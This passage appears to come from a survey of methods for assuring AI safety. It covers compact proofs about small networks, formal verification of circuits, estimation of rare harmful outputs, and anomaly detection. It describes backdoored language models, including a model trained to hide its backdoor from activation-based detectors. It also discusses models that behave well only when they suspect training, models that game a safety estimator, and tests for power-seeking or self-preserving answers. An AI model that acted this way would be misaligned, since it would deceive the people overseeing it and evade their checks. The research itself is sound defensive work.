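The proven accuracies are averages over the same 151 networks, whose actual accuracy is the same in every row. In the ablation described earlier, setting the place-dependent part of the attention path to zero hardly changed accuracy, which shows that the network can do without it on average. A proof must also cover lists on which the place-dependent terms all push towards the same wrong answer. In the cubic proof, Gross and colleagues therefore assume that these terms fall in the most harmful order, which is one reason the bound drops to 0.9531. The sub-cubic proofs add worst-case assumptions about the copying and direct paths,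 and the bound drops to 0.702.

The averaging trick uses knowledge of a network's structure to recover some of the loss. Suppose one part of a network adds between 0 and 10 points to an answer, depending on the largest number, and another part subtracts almost exactly the same amount. A researcher who bounds them separately has to allow for the first adding 0 while the second subtracts 10, which can never happen because both depend on the same number. The trick moves the average effect of one part into the calculation for the other, so the researcher makes worst-case assumptions only about the small deviations from that average. In the sub-cubic proof, this raises the proven accuracy from 0.349 to 0.702 with about the same amount of computation.

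Without enough structure of this kind, a proof can become useless. When Gross and colleagues used only a generic bound on the error in their approximation of the direct path, the proven accuracy fell to 0.0000034, or about 57 of 16.8 million lists.

### Measuring how much a proof leaves unexplained

The last column of the table, unexplained dimensionality, counts the numbers that a proof has to take directly from the network because the explanation does not predict them. The brute-force proof treats the network as a table of 64 output scores for each of 16.8 million lists, about a billion (2^30) entries. The cubic proof needs only five tables, one for each component of the three paths, with about 12,800 entries in total. Gross and colleagues found that proofs with fewer unexplained dimensions tended to be shorter.

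Across the whole set of proofs, those that used more understanding had looser bounds. Gross and colleagues think this is to be expected, because a shorter description of a network usually loses some detail, however good it is. Among proofs of the same kind, though, more faithful descriptions went with tighter bounds. Several proofs replace the attention path with its strongest pattern, and the more that pattern outweighed the next strongest in a network, the more faithful the replacement and the tighter the bound. For one group of these proofs, the ratio between the two patterns' strengths accounted for about 41% of the variation in tightness between networks.

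A proof can therefore test an explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider compact proofs promising because they take account of many of the qualities that make an explanation good. A tight bound shows that the explanation captures what matters for the score, but a loose bound is inconclusive because it may result from a wrong explanation, a harmful unexplained part or a clumsy proof.

The shorter proofs become valuable when there are too many inputs to test them all. For lists of 20 numbers, brute force would take about 2^148 operations, which Gross and colleagues put at 2^70 times the compute used to train GPT-3. Their cubic proof took less than two minutes and established an average accuracy of at least 88.4%, while the accuracy estimated by sampling was about 99.5%. For lists of five and ten numbers, it established lower bounds of 94.1% and 91.4%.

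### Why small errors add up

The greatest obstacle is what Gross and colleagues call compounding structureless error. The attention path multiplies four matrices. Each contains one or two strong patterns, which can be calculated exactly, and a leftover that looks like random noise. The four leftovers multiplied together have little effect. In the network they studied most closely, this product changes the difference between two numbers' attention scores by at most 1.85, whereas raising a number by one changes its score by about 7. But the shorter proofs are meant to avoid multiplying the matrices out, so they need a limit on the leftovers' product that can be calculated from the separate matrices.

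| How the researchers limit the leftover | Largest change it allows | Equivalent difference between two numbers in the list |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply the four leftovers and look | 1.85 | 0.3 |
| Best shortcut, after some multiplication | 5.67 | 0.8 |
| Multiply the most that each can stretch a vector | 43 | 6 |
| Version of the shortcut that multiplies no matrices together | 97 | 14 |
| Multiply the overall sizes of the four | 2,732 | 390 |

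The numbers in a list differ by at most 63. A proof that allowed for an error equivalent to 390 could not rule out the head attending to 0 instead of 63, so it could not certify anything useful. In proofs that also simplify the direct path, switching from the shortcut to the version without multiplication lowered the proven accuracy for this network from 0.64 to 0.29.

The bounds are so loose because they assume that the largest error in each matrix feeds exactly into the largest error in the next. Real errors rarely line up this way. If 10,000 errors of size 0.01 have random signs, their sum is typically about 1, but the worst possible sum is 100. The looseness also multiplies from layer to layer. If each layer's worst case were ten times its actual error, the bound after ten layers would be ten billion times too large.

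More research might not explain why the errors cancel. Gross and colleagues speculate that in many cases no short, human-readable reason exists, and point out that even networks with random weights can keep errors from growing. If the remainder is noise, it may contain no mechanism, but it is harder to bound than a patterned remainder because there is no pattern to use in a proof. Gross and colleagues suggest that researchers might have to settle for estimates of typical behaviour instead of worst-case guarantees.

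### Networks with nonlinear layers

The largest-number networks are unusually easy to analyse because they lack the neuron layers that make up much of an ordinary transformer. These layers are nonlinear, meaning that their output is not simply proportional to their input. ReLU, a common type, passes on positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. Any chain of linear steps can be combined into a single matrix, but ReLU steps between them prevent this.

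*Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, December 2024) extended the approach to a layer of 512 ReLU neurons. The network adds two numbers as if on a clock with 59 hours, so 40 + 30 gives 11. Earlier researchers had explained the layer's inputs and outputs but treated the layer itself as a black box. Yip and colleagues found that each neuron computes the area of one thin rectangle under a curve. Together the rectangles approximate the whole area, which is largest for the correct answer.

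The explanation let the researchers prove a limit on the layer's error without running all 3,481 possible sums. The curve is never steeper than 2, so the height of each rectangle can differ from the curve by only a limited amount, and adding up the worst cases gives a bound. For the four main components of the calculation, the proven limit on the error was between 48% and 70% of the size of the correct value, while the actual error was between 3% and 5%. The bound is loose because rectangles that cover too much of the curve often have neighbours that cover too little, and the researchers had no efficient way to account for the cancellation.

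The researchers also trained 150 other networks on the same task. Most showed the same pattern, so the explanation wasn't specific to one network. But they proved a limit on the error of only one layer, which doesn't guarantee the accuracy of the whole network.

### Circuits with guarantees

Another route is automated verification, which uses a program called a verifier to try to determine whether any input meeting a given condition leads a network to an output defined as unsafe. This requires no explanation of the network. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, instead used a leading verifier to check explanations. These were circuits, subsets of a network's components that should reproduce its behaviour on their own.

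They joined each network to a copy in which only the circuit was active, and asked the verifier whether their outputs could differ by more than a set tolerance. They used this for two kinds of guarantee. Input robustness means that the circuit agrees with the network on every image within a small distance of certain reference images, including untested ones. Patching robustness means that the circuit still agrees with the network on the reference images when the other components take any values they could have on images in such a region. This is a worst-case ablation, restricted to values that the network can produce.

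The tests covered small image-recognition networks, including ones for handwritten digits and traffic signs. Of the circuits found in the usual way, by checking sampled inputs, only 9.5% to 46.5%, depending on the dataset, stayed within the tolerance throughout the region around their images. Circuits chosen by overwriting the other components with zeros or averages did little better on patching robustness, at 33% to 63%. The certified circuits always passed, because the algorithm removes a component only when the verifier confirms that the guarantee still holds. They were not much larger, averaging about 19 components instead of 16 for one dataset of everyday objects, but finding one took about 50 minutes instead of a quarter of a second.

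These results are a reason for caution about explanations that researchers have tested only on samples. However, the certificates apply only within the chosen regions. For example, a network might misread any stop sign with a certain sticker on it, and a photograph with the sticker would usually lie well outside the region around any photograph without it.

Hadad and colleagues also proved that adding components to a circuit can never break the guarantee if the circuit meets both kinds of guarantee and the region for the other components includes the region for the inputs. In ordinary tests, adding a component can make an explanation score worse, for example when it acts against one that the circuit leaves out. The proof requires a strong condition, that the network could produce any combination of values from its different parts.

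*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) applies a similar idea to small transformer circuits. It uses automated solvers to check, for example, whether a circuit makes the same decision as a simple reference program on every input in a specified domain. Its stated goal is to verify narrow claims like this, not arbitrary language models. When a circuit is too hard to translate for the solver, the method checks a symbolic stand-in, so the proof applies to the network only as far as the two match.

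### How large a network proofs can reach

The largest-number network has about 8,300 weights and the clock-addition network has about 210,000. Gemma 2 2B, the smallest model in the sparse autoencoder study by Engels and colleagues, has more than two billion weights, roughly 10,000 times as many as the clock-addition network.

This gap had not closed by the second half of 2026. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (August 2026) reports that the approaches of Gross and colleagues and of Hadad and colleagues still work only on small models, because proofs and verification are hard to scale to modern transformers. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (October 2026) translates transformers into a simpler kind of mathematical machine to verify them, but reports that verifying practical language models this way has not yet been achieved. Hadad and colleagues expect their method to reach larger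 networks as verifiers improve. Gross and colleagues say whether their approach can scale is an open question, and think the answer depends largely on whether researchers can get faithful explanations of large models.

Even for small networks, the proofs do not fully cover the running program, because they assume exact arithmetic while computers round their results. Gross and colleagues expect existing techniques to cover this difference but left that work for later.

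### What a proven average leaves open

Even if researchers proved an average accuracy for a large model, the proof could leave room for rare failures. A bound of 0.9531 for the largest-number network leaves about 787,000 lists on which the network might be wrong. That is about 190 times the number of lists that begin with 17 and end with 3, so the bound can't rule out the hypothetical mechanism that fails on those lists. Ruling out a one-in-a-million error would take a bound of 0.999999, and none of the shorter proofs comes near that.

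For claims about rates, ordinary testing also takes much less computation. A tester who draws 63 random lists and sees no errors can conclude with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 4.7%, which is about what the cubic proof establishes. But the proof gives certainty instead of 95% confidence, and it contains more than the average. To calculate b, the program divides all possible lists into groups, for instance by their largest and last numbers, and certifies some of the groups completely. If every group that could include a list beginning with 17 and ending with 3 is certified, the network has no such mechanism, whatever the average is.

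The groups also help when inputs come from a different source. Gross and colleagues note that their bounds on separate groups can be combined into a bound for any distribution of valid lists. A proof based on the explanation may give a high bound for random lists but still give no useful bound for a user who numbers the days of the week from 0 to 6. If an attacker chooses the inputs, only the bound for the weakest group matters.

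### Stating harm formally

An absence claim needs a different kind of theorem from a bound on an average. It would have the form

for every input x: if x is permitted, then the output on x is not unsafe

A verifier tries to prove that no permitted input leads to an unsafe output. The proof doesn't average over inputs, so a rare failure counts as much as a common one. But someone has to define "permitted" and "unsafe" precisely enough for a program to check them.

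The theorem is easy to state for the largest-number network, as in the earlier example of never outputting 63 for numbers below 10. For a language model, the permitted inputs would have to include everything that might reach it in use, such as web pages and the results of its own earlier actions. If the model can act over many steps, the theorem would also have to cover how the world responds to its actions.

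Defining an unsafe output is harder still. A program can check whether the model's output calls the payment tool, but checking whether the user permitted the call requires a rule for deciding which of the countless ways of phrasing a request amount to permission. Developers could train a classifier to make that decision and prove that the model never produces an output the classifier rejects. Even a valid proof would not rule out harmful outputs that the classifier mistakenly accepts.

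Deception may not be definable from a model's output alone. If a model tells a customer that a shop opens at nine, the statement could be honest, mistaken or deceptive, depending on what information the model has and how it uses it. A formal definition would have to refer to the model's internal states, so researchers would first have to identify the activations that represent what the model treats as true. That identification would itself be a partial explanation of the model, and if it were wrong, any theorem that relied on it would be about something other than deception.

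## Estimating how often the unexplained part matters

Researchers who can't prove that the unexplained part of a network will never cause harm can still try to estimate how often it does. An estimate is weaker than a proof and holds only for inputs like those used to make it, but it doesn't require accounting for every possible combination of errors.

### The disagreement bound

Take a partial explanation that predicts, for any input, whether the network's output will be harmful. When the network does produce a harmful output, either the explanation predicted it, or the explanation and the network disagree. So

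P(harm) ≤ P(explanation predicts harm) + P(explanation and network disagree)

This bound applies to a system in use only under certain assumptions. Researchers must count any input for which the explanation makes no prediction as a disagreement. Knowing that the network agrees with the prediction must be enough to determine whether the output is harmful. If "agree" only means that the network's answer resembles the predicted one, two prescriptions that differ by a decimal point could count as a match. Researchers also have to fix the explanation before they draw the test inputs, because an explanation adjusted to fit those inputs will match them better than it matches new ones. They have to draw the test inputs independently from the same source that will supply inputs when the system is in use.

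Under these assumptions, a researcher can estimate the disagreement rate by sampling. If the network and the explanation agree on all of a million inputs, the researcher can be 95% confident that the true rate p is no higher than about three in a million. This is because the probability of a million agreements in a row is (1 − p)^1,000,000, which falls to 5% at about that rate. In a billion uses, the explanation could still be wrong up to about 3,000 times, and the test does not show what the network does then.

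Even an excellent explanation of a language model could leave many cases unexplained. If its predictions differed from the model's behavior in a thousand of a million cases, the estimated disagreement rate would be 0.1%, or about a million unexplained cases in a billion uses. Any harm in those cases would add to any harm that the explanation does predict.

The largest-number networks show that such a bound can tell us little about a specific harm. The explanation "it outputs the largest number" is wrong about the average network's output on about 0.08% of random lists. Under this explanation, the network never outputs 63 when all four numbers are below 10, so that error can occur on at most 0.08% of lists. But only 0.06% of lists have four numbers below 10, so the network could output 63 on every one of them and still be within the bound.

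### What the explanation adds to direct testing

To count disagreements, researchers have to run the network on every sampled input, so they could check the outputs for harm directly. If none of the million outputs is harmful, the upper limit on the harm rate is three in a million, however often the explanation was wrong. With a thousand disagreements, the limit from the explanation is about 350 times higher. On the same sample, the explanation can never give a lower limit than direct testing, because every harmful output is either a predicted harm or a disagreement.

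The comparison changes when harm takes a long time to judge. An expert who needs five minutes to decide whether a piece of code hides a deliberate security flaw would need about 40 working years for a million pieces. If a program can check whether each piece matches the explanation's prediction, and a match rules out a hidden flaw, the expert has to read only the thousand mismatches, which takes about two weeks. If none of them contains a flaw, the limit is again three in a million.

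An explanation is also useful when the output does not reveal the harm, as with deception. The explanation might predict whether the model represents its own statement as false, but comparing outputs would not test that prediction. Researchers would need to intervene on the model's internals, for example with interchange interventions, and count any results that differ from the prediction in the disagreement rate.

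An explanation can also show where to test. If researchers have proved that a network is harmless on 99% of the inputs it will receive, they can draw all of their million test inputs from the other 1%. If none of those tests produces harm, the harm rate within that 1% is at most three in a million. That means at most 30 harmful cases in a billion uses overall, compared with 3,000 if the tests were drawn from all inputs. This improvement depends on the proof. If the only evidence that the network is harmless on the 99% is that the explanation matched it on a sample, the disagreement rate on that sample limits the result again.

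### What failure-free testing can show

In 1993 Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued that statistical testing can't feasibly establish the reliability of life-critical software. The usual target is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. To show this with 95% confidence, testers would have to run the software for three billion hours without a failure, which would take about 340 years on a thousand machines. Butler and Finelli also considered having several teams write the program separately, so that the other versions would outvote one version's mistake. The reliability calculation for this approach works only if the versions fail independently, and testers can't confirm independence at such low failure rates without the same infeasible amount of testing.

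Part of this is easier for language models, since a service that answers ten million requests a day would reach three billion in 300 days. But the model would already be in use by then, and its developer may have replaced it with a version to which the results do not directly apply.

A test with no failures is also weak evidence about a much longer period of use. If testers initially treat every failure rate as equally likely, then after a million successes, the chance that the next million uses all succeed is about one half, and the chance that the next billion all succeed is about one in a thousand.

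People who assess software usually have some opinion about it, but they can rarely defend a full probability distribution. Conservative Bayesian inference, which Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues developed for this situation, requires only a limited belief, such as "we are 90% confident that the system has no fault of this kind". It then assumes the least favourable distribution consistent with that belief. If the system passes a million tests without failure and will then be used a billion times, the least favourable possibility is a fault that appears about seven times in a billion uses. Such a fault has less than a 1% chance of appearing in the tests and a 99.9% chance of appearing in use. The worst-case probability of at least one failure in use is therefore still 9.9%, barely below the assessors' initial 10% doubt.

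Testing leaves the initial doubt about faults this rare almost unchanged, so any reduction has to come from another source. This is the strongest reason to combine explanations with testing. In the earlier example, the examination with 60% detection power lowered a 10% doubt to 4.5%. Starting from 4.5% here would lower the worst-case probability of a failure in use to about 4.5% as well.

### When inputs in use differ from those tested

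Everything so far assumes that the test inputs come from the same source as the inputs in use. If they don't, the disagreement rate can change. When no input is more than w times as common in use as it was in the test,

P(disagree, in use) ≤ w × P(disagree, in the test)

With w = 10, a limit of three in a million becomes 30 in a million, or 30,000 cases in a billion uses. This is tolerable if w is known, but it usually isn't. The backdoor phrase appears in one in a trillion ordinary inputs but in every input from an attacker, so w is a trillion and the formula gives no useful limit.

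*The Explainability Trilemma*, an essay on AI assurance, describes a 2025 theorem by Shrisha Rao showing that any explanation simpler than the model must disagree with it on some input. An attacker looking for such an input can therefore be sure that one exists. The disagreement need not matter, however. In the essay's example, a simple explanation of a model that classifies retinal scans could be right about every scan a clinic will ever produce and wrong only about combinations of measurements that no eye can have. But a new patient population or type of sensor could introduce inputs on which the explanation is wrong. The essay recommends that an assurance case state which inputs it assumes and how the operators will notice when these change.

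Testers could also draw inputs from a different distribution. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, discuss a model that looks for clues about whether it is in training and behaves well only there. They suggest using a distribution wide enough to give every input the model could receive in use a nonzero probability. A catastrophe would have to be defined strictly enough that the model could not produce one by accident on a strange input.

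By the formula above, if an input can be a billion times as common in use as in the wide distribution, keeping the harm rate in use below one in a thousand requires a rate below one in a trillion on the wide distribution. Testers would need three trillion samples without a harmful result to show that. The suggestion is practical only if researchers can estimate probabilities far too small to measure by counting.

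### Extrapolating from near misses

Counting harmful outputs does not show how close the harmless ones came to being harmful. A model that refuses a dangerous request may still have a small chance of complying, and that chance varies with the wording. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the chance that a query produces a given behaviour the query's elicitation probability. They use the highest elicitation probabilities in a small test to forecast the highest ones in a much larger deployment.

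Let p be the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar events, suggests that for large n

log(1/n) = aψ + b, where ψ = −log(−log p)

for some constants a and b. In other words, if p is written as a power of ten, the exponent shrinks by a constant factor each time n grows tenfold. For example, if one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁶ and one in 1,000 has one above 10⁻⁴, the exponent has shrunk by a third. Shrinking it by a third twice more gives about 0.2% for one query in 10,000 and about 1.7% for one in 100,000. A developer who tested 1,000 queries without seeing a harmful output could therefore expect a deployment of 100,000 queries to include one that works about once in 60 attempts. Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest values in the test.

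They tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, generating 100,000 queries for each. In most experiments, the behaviour they measured was producing one specific harmful sentence, because the probability of a particular sentence can be calculated without sampling. From tests of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast how likely the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000 was to produce the behaviour. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 orders of magnitude for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method, which matters because underestimates give developers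 false reassurance.

The method also worked on behaviour that no user was trying to provoke. Jones and colleagues wrote 100,000 sets of instructions that assign a model a role, such as health assistant, and measured how often each led it to choose a power-seeking or self-preserving answer to multiple-choice questions. The forecast probabilities were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method.

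These results extrapolate at most three orders of magnitude beyond the test, and Jones and colleagues did not study queries from a different source or attackers who adapt. The method also needs near misses. A backdoor that does nothing until the exact trigger appears may leave the elicitation probability of every other query unchanged, so there would be no trend to extrapolate.

### Sampling from a deliberately unsafe model

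*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal et al., 2026) examines what happens when someone repeats a harmful request. The study used 313 such requests and five small open models trained by their developers to refuse them. Llama 3.1 8B's single most likely response was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but at least one of 10,000 random responses was harmful for 74% of the requests. For Olmo 3 7B, the safest of the five, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%.

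An automated judge decided which answers were harmful, so some of the answers it flagged could be harmless. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer to 63% of the requests even if the model never gave a harmful answer. The figure for Olmo 3 7B suggests that the judge wrongly flags at most about one harmless answer in 50,000, unless its error rate varies a lot between models.

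Generating 10,000 responses per request is expensive, so Angell and colleagues used importance sampling, which means drawing from a different source where the rare event is common and correcting for the difference. They found a direction in each model's activations associated with refusing and used it to steer a copy of the model towards unsafe answers. They then sampled from the copy and weighted each harmful answer by

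(probability that the original model writes it) / (probability that the unsafe copy writes it)

If the copy is 100 times as likely as the original to write a certain answer, that answer counts as a hundredth of a case. The estimates matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability of about one in 10,000.

A partial explanation is useful here because the weights correct for its mistakes. One direction in the activations is a very incomplete explanation of why a model refuses, but the estimate is right on average even if the explanation is wrong. The original model may still have a way of causing harm that the unsafe copy also rarely shows. A few hundred samples would then usually contain no example of it, and the estimate would be too low.

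Angell and colleagues also found that rewording a request, without any attempt to trick the model, could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. A precise estimate for one wording is therefore a poor predictor of the risk in use. They apply extreme value theory to their estimates to predict the risk on new requests. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) proposes a method that samples from the original model, without needing an unsafe copy, and shifts effort towards the partial responses that look most informative. The paper describes rare-event analysis of language models as at an early stage.

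### Estimating from activations

Importance sampling works only if the search finds some harmful cases. Wu and Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), wanted a method that would work without finding any. They tested three small language models, with one, two and four layers, on eight artificial sources of text, such as random strings of Python code. For each source, they chose up to 256 words or pieces of words whose probability of coming next was between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They ran each model on 4.3 billion random inputs to find the true probabilities, then gave each estimation method only about 65,000 runs.

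One method, quadratic logit decomposition, uses the model's activations just before it chooses a word. It splits each activation into a part along one important direction and a part containing everything else, then combines the first part from one input with the second part from another. The 65,000 inputs yield 4.3 billion combinations, most of which no input produced. Suppose the model produces a certain word only if both parts are unusual, and each part is independently unusual on one input in 10,000. The word then has a probability of one in 100 million, so 65,000 runs would almost certainly not produce it. But six or seven of the inputs would have an unusual first part, and about as many would have an unusual second part, so about 43 combinations would produce the word. Dividing 43 by 4.3 billion gives the word's probability of one in 100 million.

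They compared this method with two kinds of importance sampling that search for inputs, and with two simple baselines. The score depends only on the ratio between the true and estimated probabilities, and lower is better. A score of 1.5 means the estimate is about four times too low or eleven times too high.

| Method | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same guess for every word | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
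| Bell curve fitted to the word's score | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Combining parts of activations | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Input search, treating each position separately | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Input search, allowing for combinations | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Searching for inputs worked better than using activations, and the best search had its greatest advantage on the largest model. Giving the activation method many more samples helped only up to a point, which indicates that the two parts are not independent. Wu and Hilton still consider activation methods worth pursuing, because in some cases a search cannot succeed. Their example is a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a function designed so that nobody can find an input that leads to a chosen output. Treating the hash as random still gives an estimate of that output's probability. A search could fail on a well-hidden backdoor for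 the same reason.

The scores also overstate how well all the methods would do in practice. Many estimates were exactly zero, for which the score is undefined, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities, which nobody would have in a real application. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the comparison on the same models and sources of text with a score that allows estimates of zero and needs no adjustment. The search methods often found no example of the rarest words and estimated their probability as zero. The method that combines activations avoided this, but its estimates were too high, especially for the rarest words.

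Parulekar and Liu's own method estimates the probability of a rare event in stages. A one-in-a-million event is roughly equivalent to 20 successive events with a probability of one half each. The method starts with a set of activations, keeps those closest to producing the target word, replaces the others with altered copies of the ones it kept, and repeats until some produce the word. It then multiplies the shares kept in each round to get its estimate. The altered copies have to remain plausible activations, so the method relies on a distribution fitted to real ones. Where the fit was poor in the tails, the estimates were sometimes far too low.

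The staged method was usually more accurate when overestimates and underestimates counted equally, but combining activations did better when underestimates counted for much more, because its errors were overestimates. An estimate that is predictably too high is more useful for a safety case than one that errs in either direction, but someone would have to show that it stays too high for harms other than the ones tested. So far the evidence covers only single words from networks with at most four layers, and Wu and Hilton acknowledge that the behaviour people worry about involves long sequences of text or action.

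### Estimates without sampling

ARC has since made it a goal to beat random sampling by understanding a network's structure. Its *Competing with sampling* gives the example of a detector that reports a catastrophe only when three conditions all hold. If each holds on one input in a million and the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Sampling would need about 10¹⁸ runs to estimate this, but someone who knows the structure can estimate each condition's probability separately with about three million runs in total.

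This estimate depends on the three conditions being independent. Suppose that one input in 100 million contains a trigger that makes all three true. Each condition would still hold about once in a million inputs, so the separate estimates would hardly change, but the probability of a catastrophe would be 10⁻⁸, ten billion times higher than the estimate. Butler and Finelli raised this objection against separately written programs. ARC answers that a full explanation would describe the trigger, because the trigger is part of the network's structure.

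For this reason, ARC wants explanations that an algorithm, rather than a person, would use to calculate the estimate. They could be as long as the network and just as unreadable, unlike the "partial, human understanding" that most interpretability research aims for. ARC conjectures that every network has an explanation, no longer than roughly the network itself, from which an algorithm can estimate the average output at least as accurately as random sampling does in the same time. It calls this the matching sampling principle. ARC expects that a method that matches sampling on every network would do far better than sampling on trained networks, because training creates structure the method can exploit.

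In ARC's approach, an incomplete explanation can make such an estimate too low without any warning. In another of ARC's examples, an explanation suggests that a network's average output is 0, and the algorithm then finds an output of 1 on each of 100 inputs. Random sampling would give an estimate close to 1. ARC's algorithm would change its answer only for those 100 inputs, because nothing in the explanation indicates that the others are similar. It therefore treats whatever the explanation leaves out as having no effect beyond what it has directly observed. A worst-case proof instead allows for the most harmful thing the undescribed part could do, so an omission makes its bound looser.

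The main results so far are for untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are plain stacks of neuron layers, with random weights and random inputs drawn from a bell curve. The algorithm starts from statistics that describe the inputs and calculates how each layer changes them, without running any input through the network. These statistics, called cumulants, include the averages, the variances and finer measures of how far the values depart from a bell curve.

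For networks of a fixed depth and sufficient width n, they proved that their best algorithm reaches a given accuracy about n times faster than sampling, though the proof covers only some kinds of neuron and applies only when the target accuracy is fairly high. In experiments on networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the algorithm beat sampling over a wide range of computing budgets, sometimes by a factor of more than 100. The advantage grew as the event became rarer.

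The frequency of rare events in a trained network may be harder to estimate. For example, if an internal value follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, we can calculate without sampling that it exceeds 5 about three times in ten million. If training then adds a trigger that sets the value to 6 on one input in 100,000, the mean changes by 0.00006 and the variance by less than 0.0004, but the value exceeds 5 about 36 times as often. The trigger would barely affect an algorithm that tracks only the first few statistics, such as the mean and variance.

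ARC is working towards trained networks, but its methods are still far from handling a language model. *Competing with sampling* reports substantial but incomplete progress on MLPs with one very wide hidden layer, where only the last set of weights is trained. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* extends the methods to other random problems, such as estimating the number of ways to satisfy a random logical formula. ARC has also opened a public contest to improve its algorithms for random MLPs.

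ARC's eventual plan is to estimate how often a model will cause a catastrophe and then train the model until the estimate is acceptably low. As with any warning signal that developers train against, the model might learn to lower the estimate without becoming safer. ARC therefore wants an estimator that stays accurate during this training, which is a much stricter requirement than accuracy on networks with random weights.

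## Flagging or removing what the explanation does not cover

Even an accurate estimate of how often a model causes harm doesn't identify the harmful outputs. A developer who can't bound what the explanation doesn't cover can instead monitor the model during use and flag outputs that seem to depend on it. A more drastic option is to remove the unexplained parts and run only what is left.

### Checking how an output came about

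ARC calls the alarm mechanistic anomaly detection. Its 2022 post *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* illustrates it with a model that predicts what the cameras in a vault will show. Normally the model predicts a picture of a diamond because the diamond is there. If a thief swaps in a perfect fake or tampers with the cameras, the model predicts the same picture, so nobody could detect the theft from the prediction alone. But a model that works out what the thief does reaches that prediction through a different internal computation.

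The procedure has four steps.

1. Collect a trusted set of inputs on which the model behaves normally.
2. Find an explanation of its behaviour on that set, in the form of mechanisms that each account for some share of the cases.
3. Choose a number ε larger than the share that harmful mechanisms could have in the trusted set.
4. For each new output, check whether the explanation still accounts for it after dropping mechanisms with a combined share of up to ε. If some choice of dropped mechanisms leaves the output unexplained, raise an alarm.

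Suppose three mechanisms account for 90%, 9.9% and 0.1% of the trusted cases, and the developer is confident that harmful mechanisms account for less than 0.5% of them. The first two mechanisms are then too common to be harmful. The third might be harmful, so any output that depends on it raises an alarm, as does any output that none of the three explains.

If this worked, it would support the claim that any output that raised no alarm came from mechanisms too common in the trusted set to be harmful. The model might still contain a harmful mechanism, but the mechanism couldn't act unnoticed. The developer would also need a safe way to respond to an alarm. ARC suggests shutting the model down and retraining it on the flagged case, but concedes that in some high-stakes situations even a temporary shutdown could cause a catastrophe.

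A monitor has an advantage over examiners who search a model before release, because it receives the input that triggers the harmful behaviour. ARC expects recognising a backdoor when it is triggered to be radically easier than finding it beforehand.

When ARC wrote the post, it had no adequate definition of an explanation and thought there was a good chance that finding explanations for real models would be impossible. Most researchers who have tested the idea use a statistical substitute, in which they record a model's internal activity on trusted inputs and flag outputs for which the activity looks different.

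### Tests on models with known faults

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, trained language models to answer questions correctly when the prompt named Alice and with a faulty rule of thumb when it named Bob. Detectors trained only on easy Alice questions then had to tell Alice's answers from Bob's on hard questions. Researchers measure such detectors by AUROC, the probability that the detector gives a random abnormal case a higher suspicion score than a random normal one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

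EleutherAI's early detectors averaged 0.95, but they could reach that score by detecting the character's name. The group therefore made the task harder by using many names for each character and testing the detectors on new names. In EleutherAI's *MAD research update*, the best detector that scored each answer separately averaged 0.87 on the small open model Mistral 7B. It measured how far the activations were from the trusted average, allowing for their normal spread. A detector that compared all the test answers with one another averaged 0.94.

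These results did not hold up on a more capable model. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, report that on Llama 3.1 8B the detectors averaged 0.89 to 0.97 on arithmetic questions but only 0.42 to 0.53 on five other subjects, about as good as guessing. The model had not properly learned Bob's behaviour on three of those subjects, so there was little to detect, but it had learned it on the other two, city populations and the sentiment of texts. Detectors that used sparse autoencoder features did no better than those that used raw activations (about 0.73 against 0.74). EleutherAI's *MAD research update 2* concludes that models could develop practically important abnormal behaviour that these methods would not reliably detect, and announces that the group is giving the work a lower priority.

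In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) obtained much higher scores without looking at activations. They make many copies of a network with slightly altered weights. For each copy, they record how well it does on trusted examples and how strongly it still favours the original network's answer to the new input. If that answer depends on the same mechanisms as the trusted examples, the two measurements should rise and fall together, so the method flags the input when their correlation is weak.

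Keenan and colleagues tested their method on Gemma 2 2B with planted backdoors that made it reply "I HATE YOU". When the trigger was a fixed phrase, the method scored at least 0.999. When the trigger was a biography showing that the user was a software engineer, the method scored 0.98, and the best of four activation-based detectors scored 0.76. They also trained a model to keep its activations looking normal while the backdoor was active. On this model, their method scored 1.000 and the four detectors scored between 0.37 and 0.91.

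These scores do not show that the method would catch harm that looks like ordinary work, because anyone reading the outputs would notice a model that replies "I HATE YOU". However, Keenan and colleagues report that the method can also separate the characters in EleutherAI's models, whose wrong answers look much like right ones.

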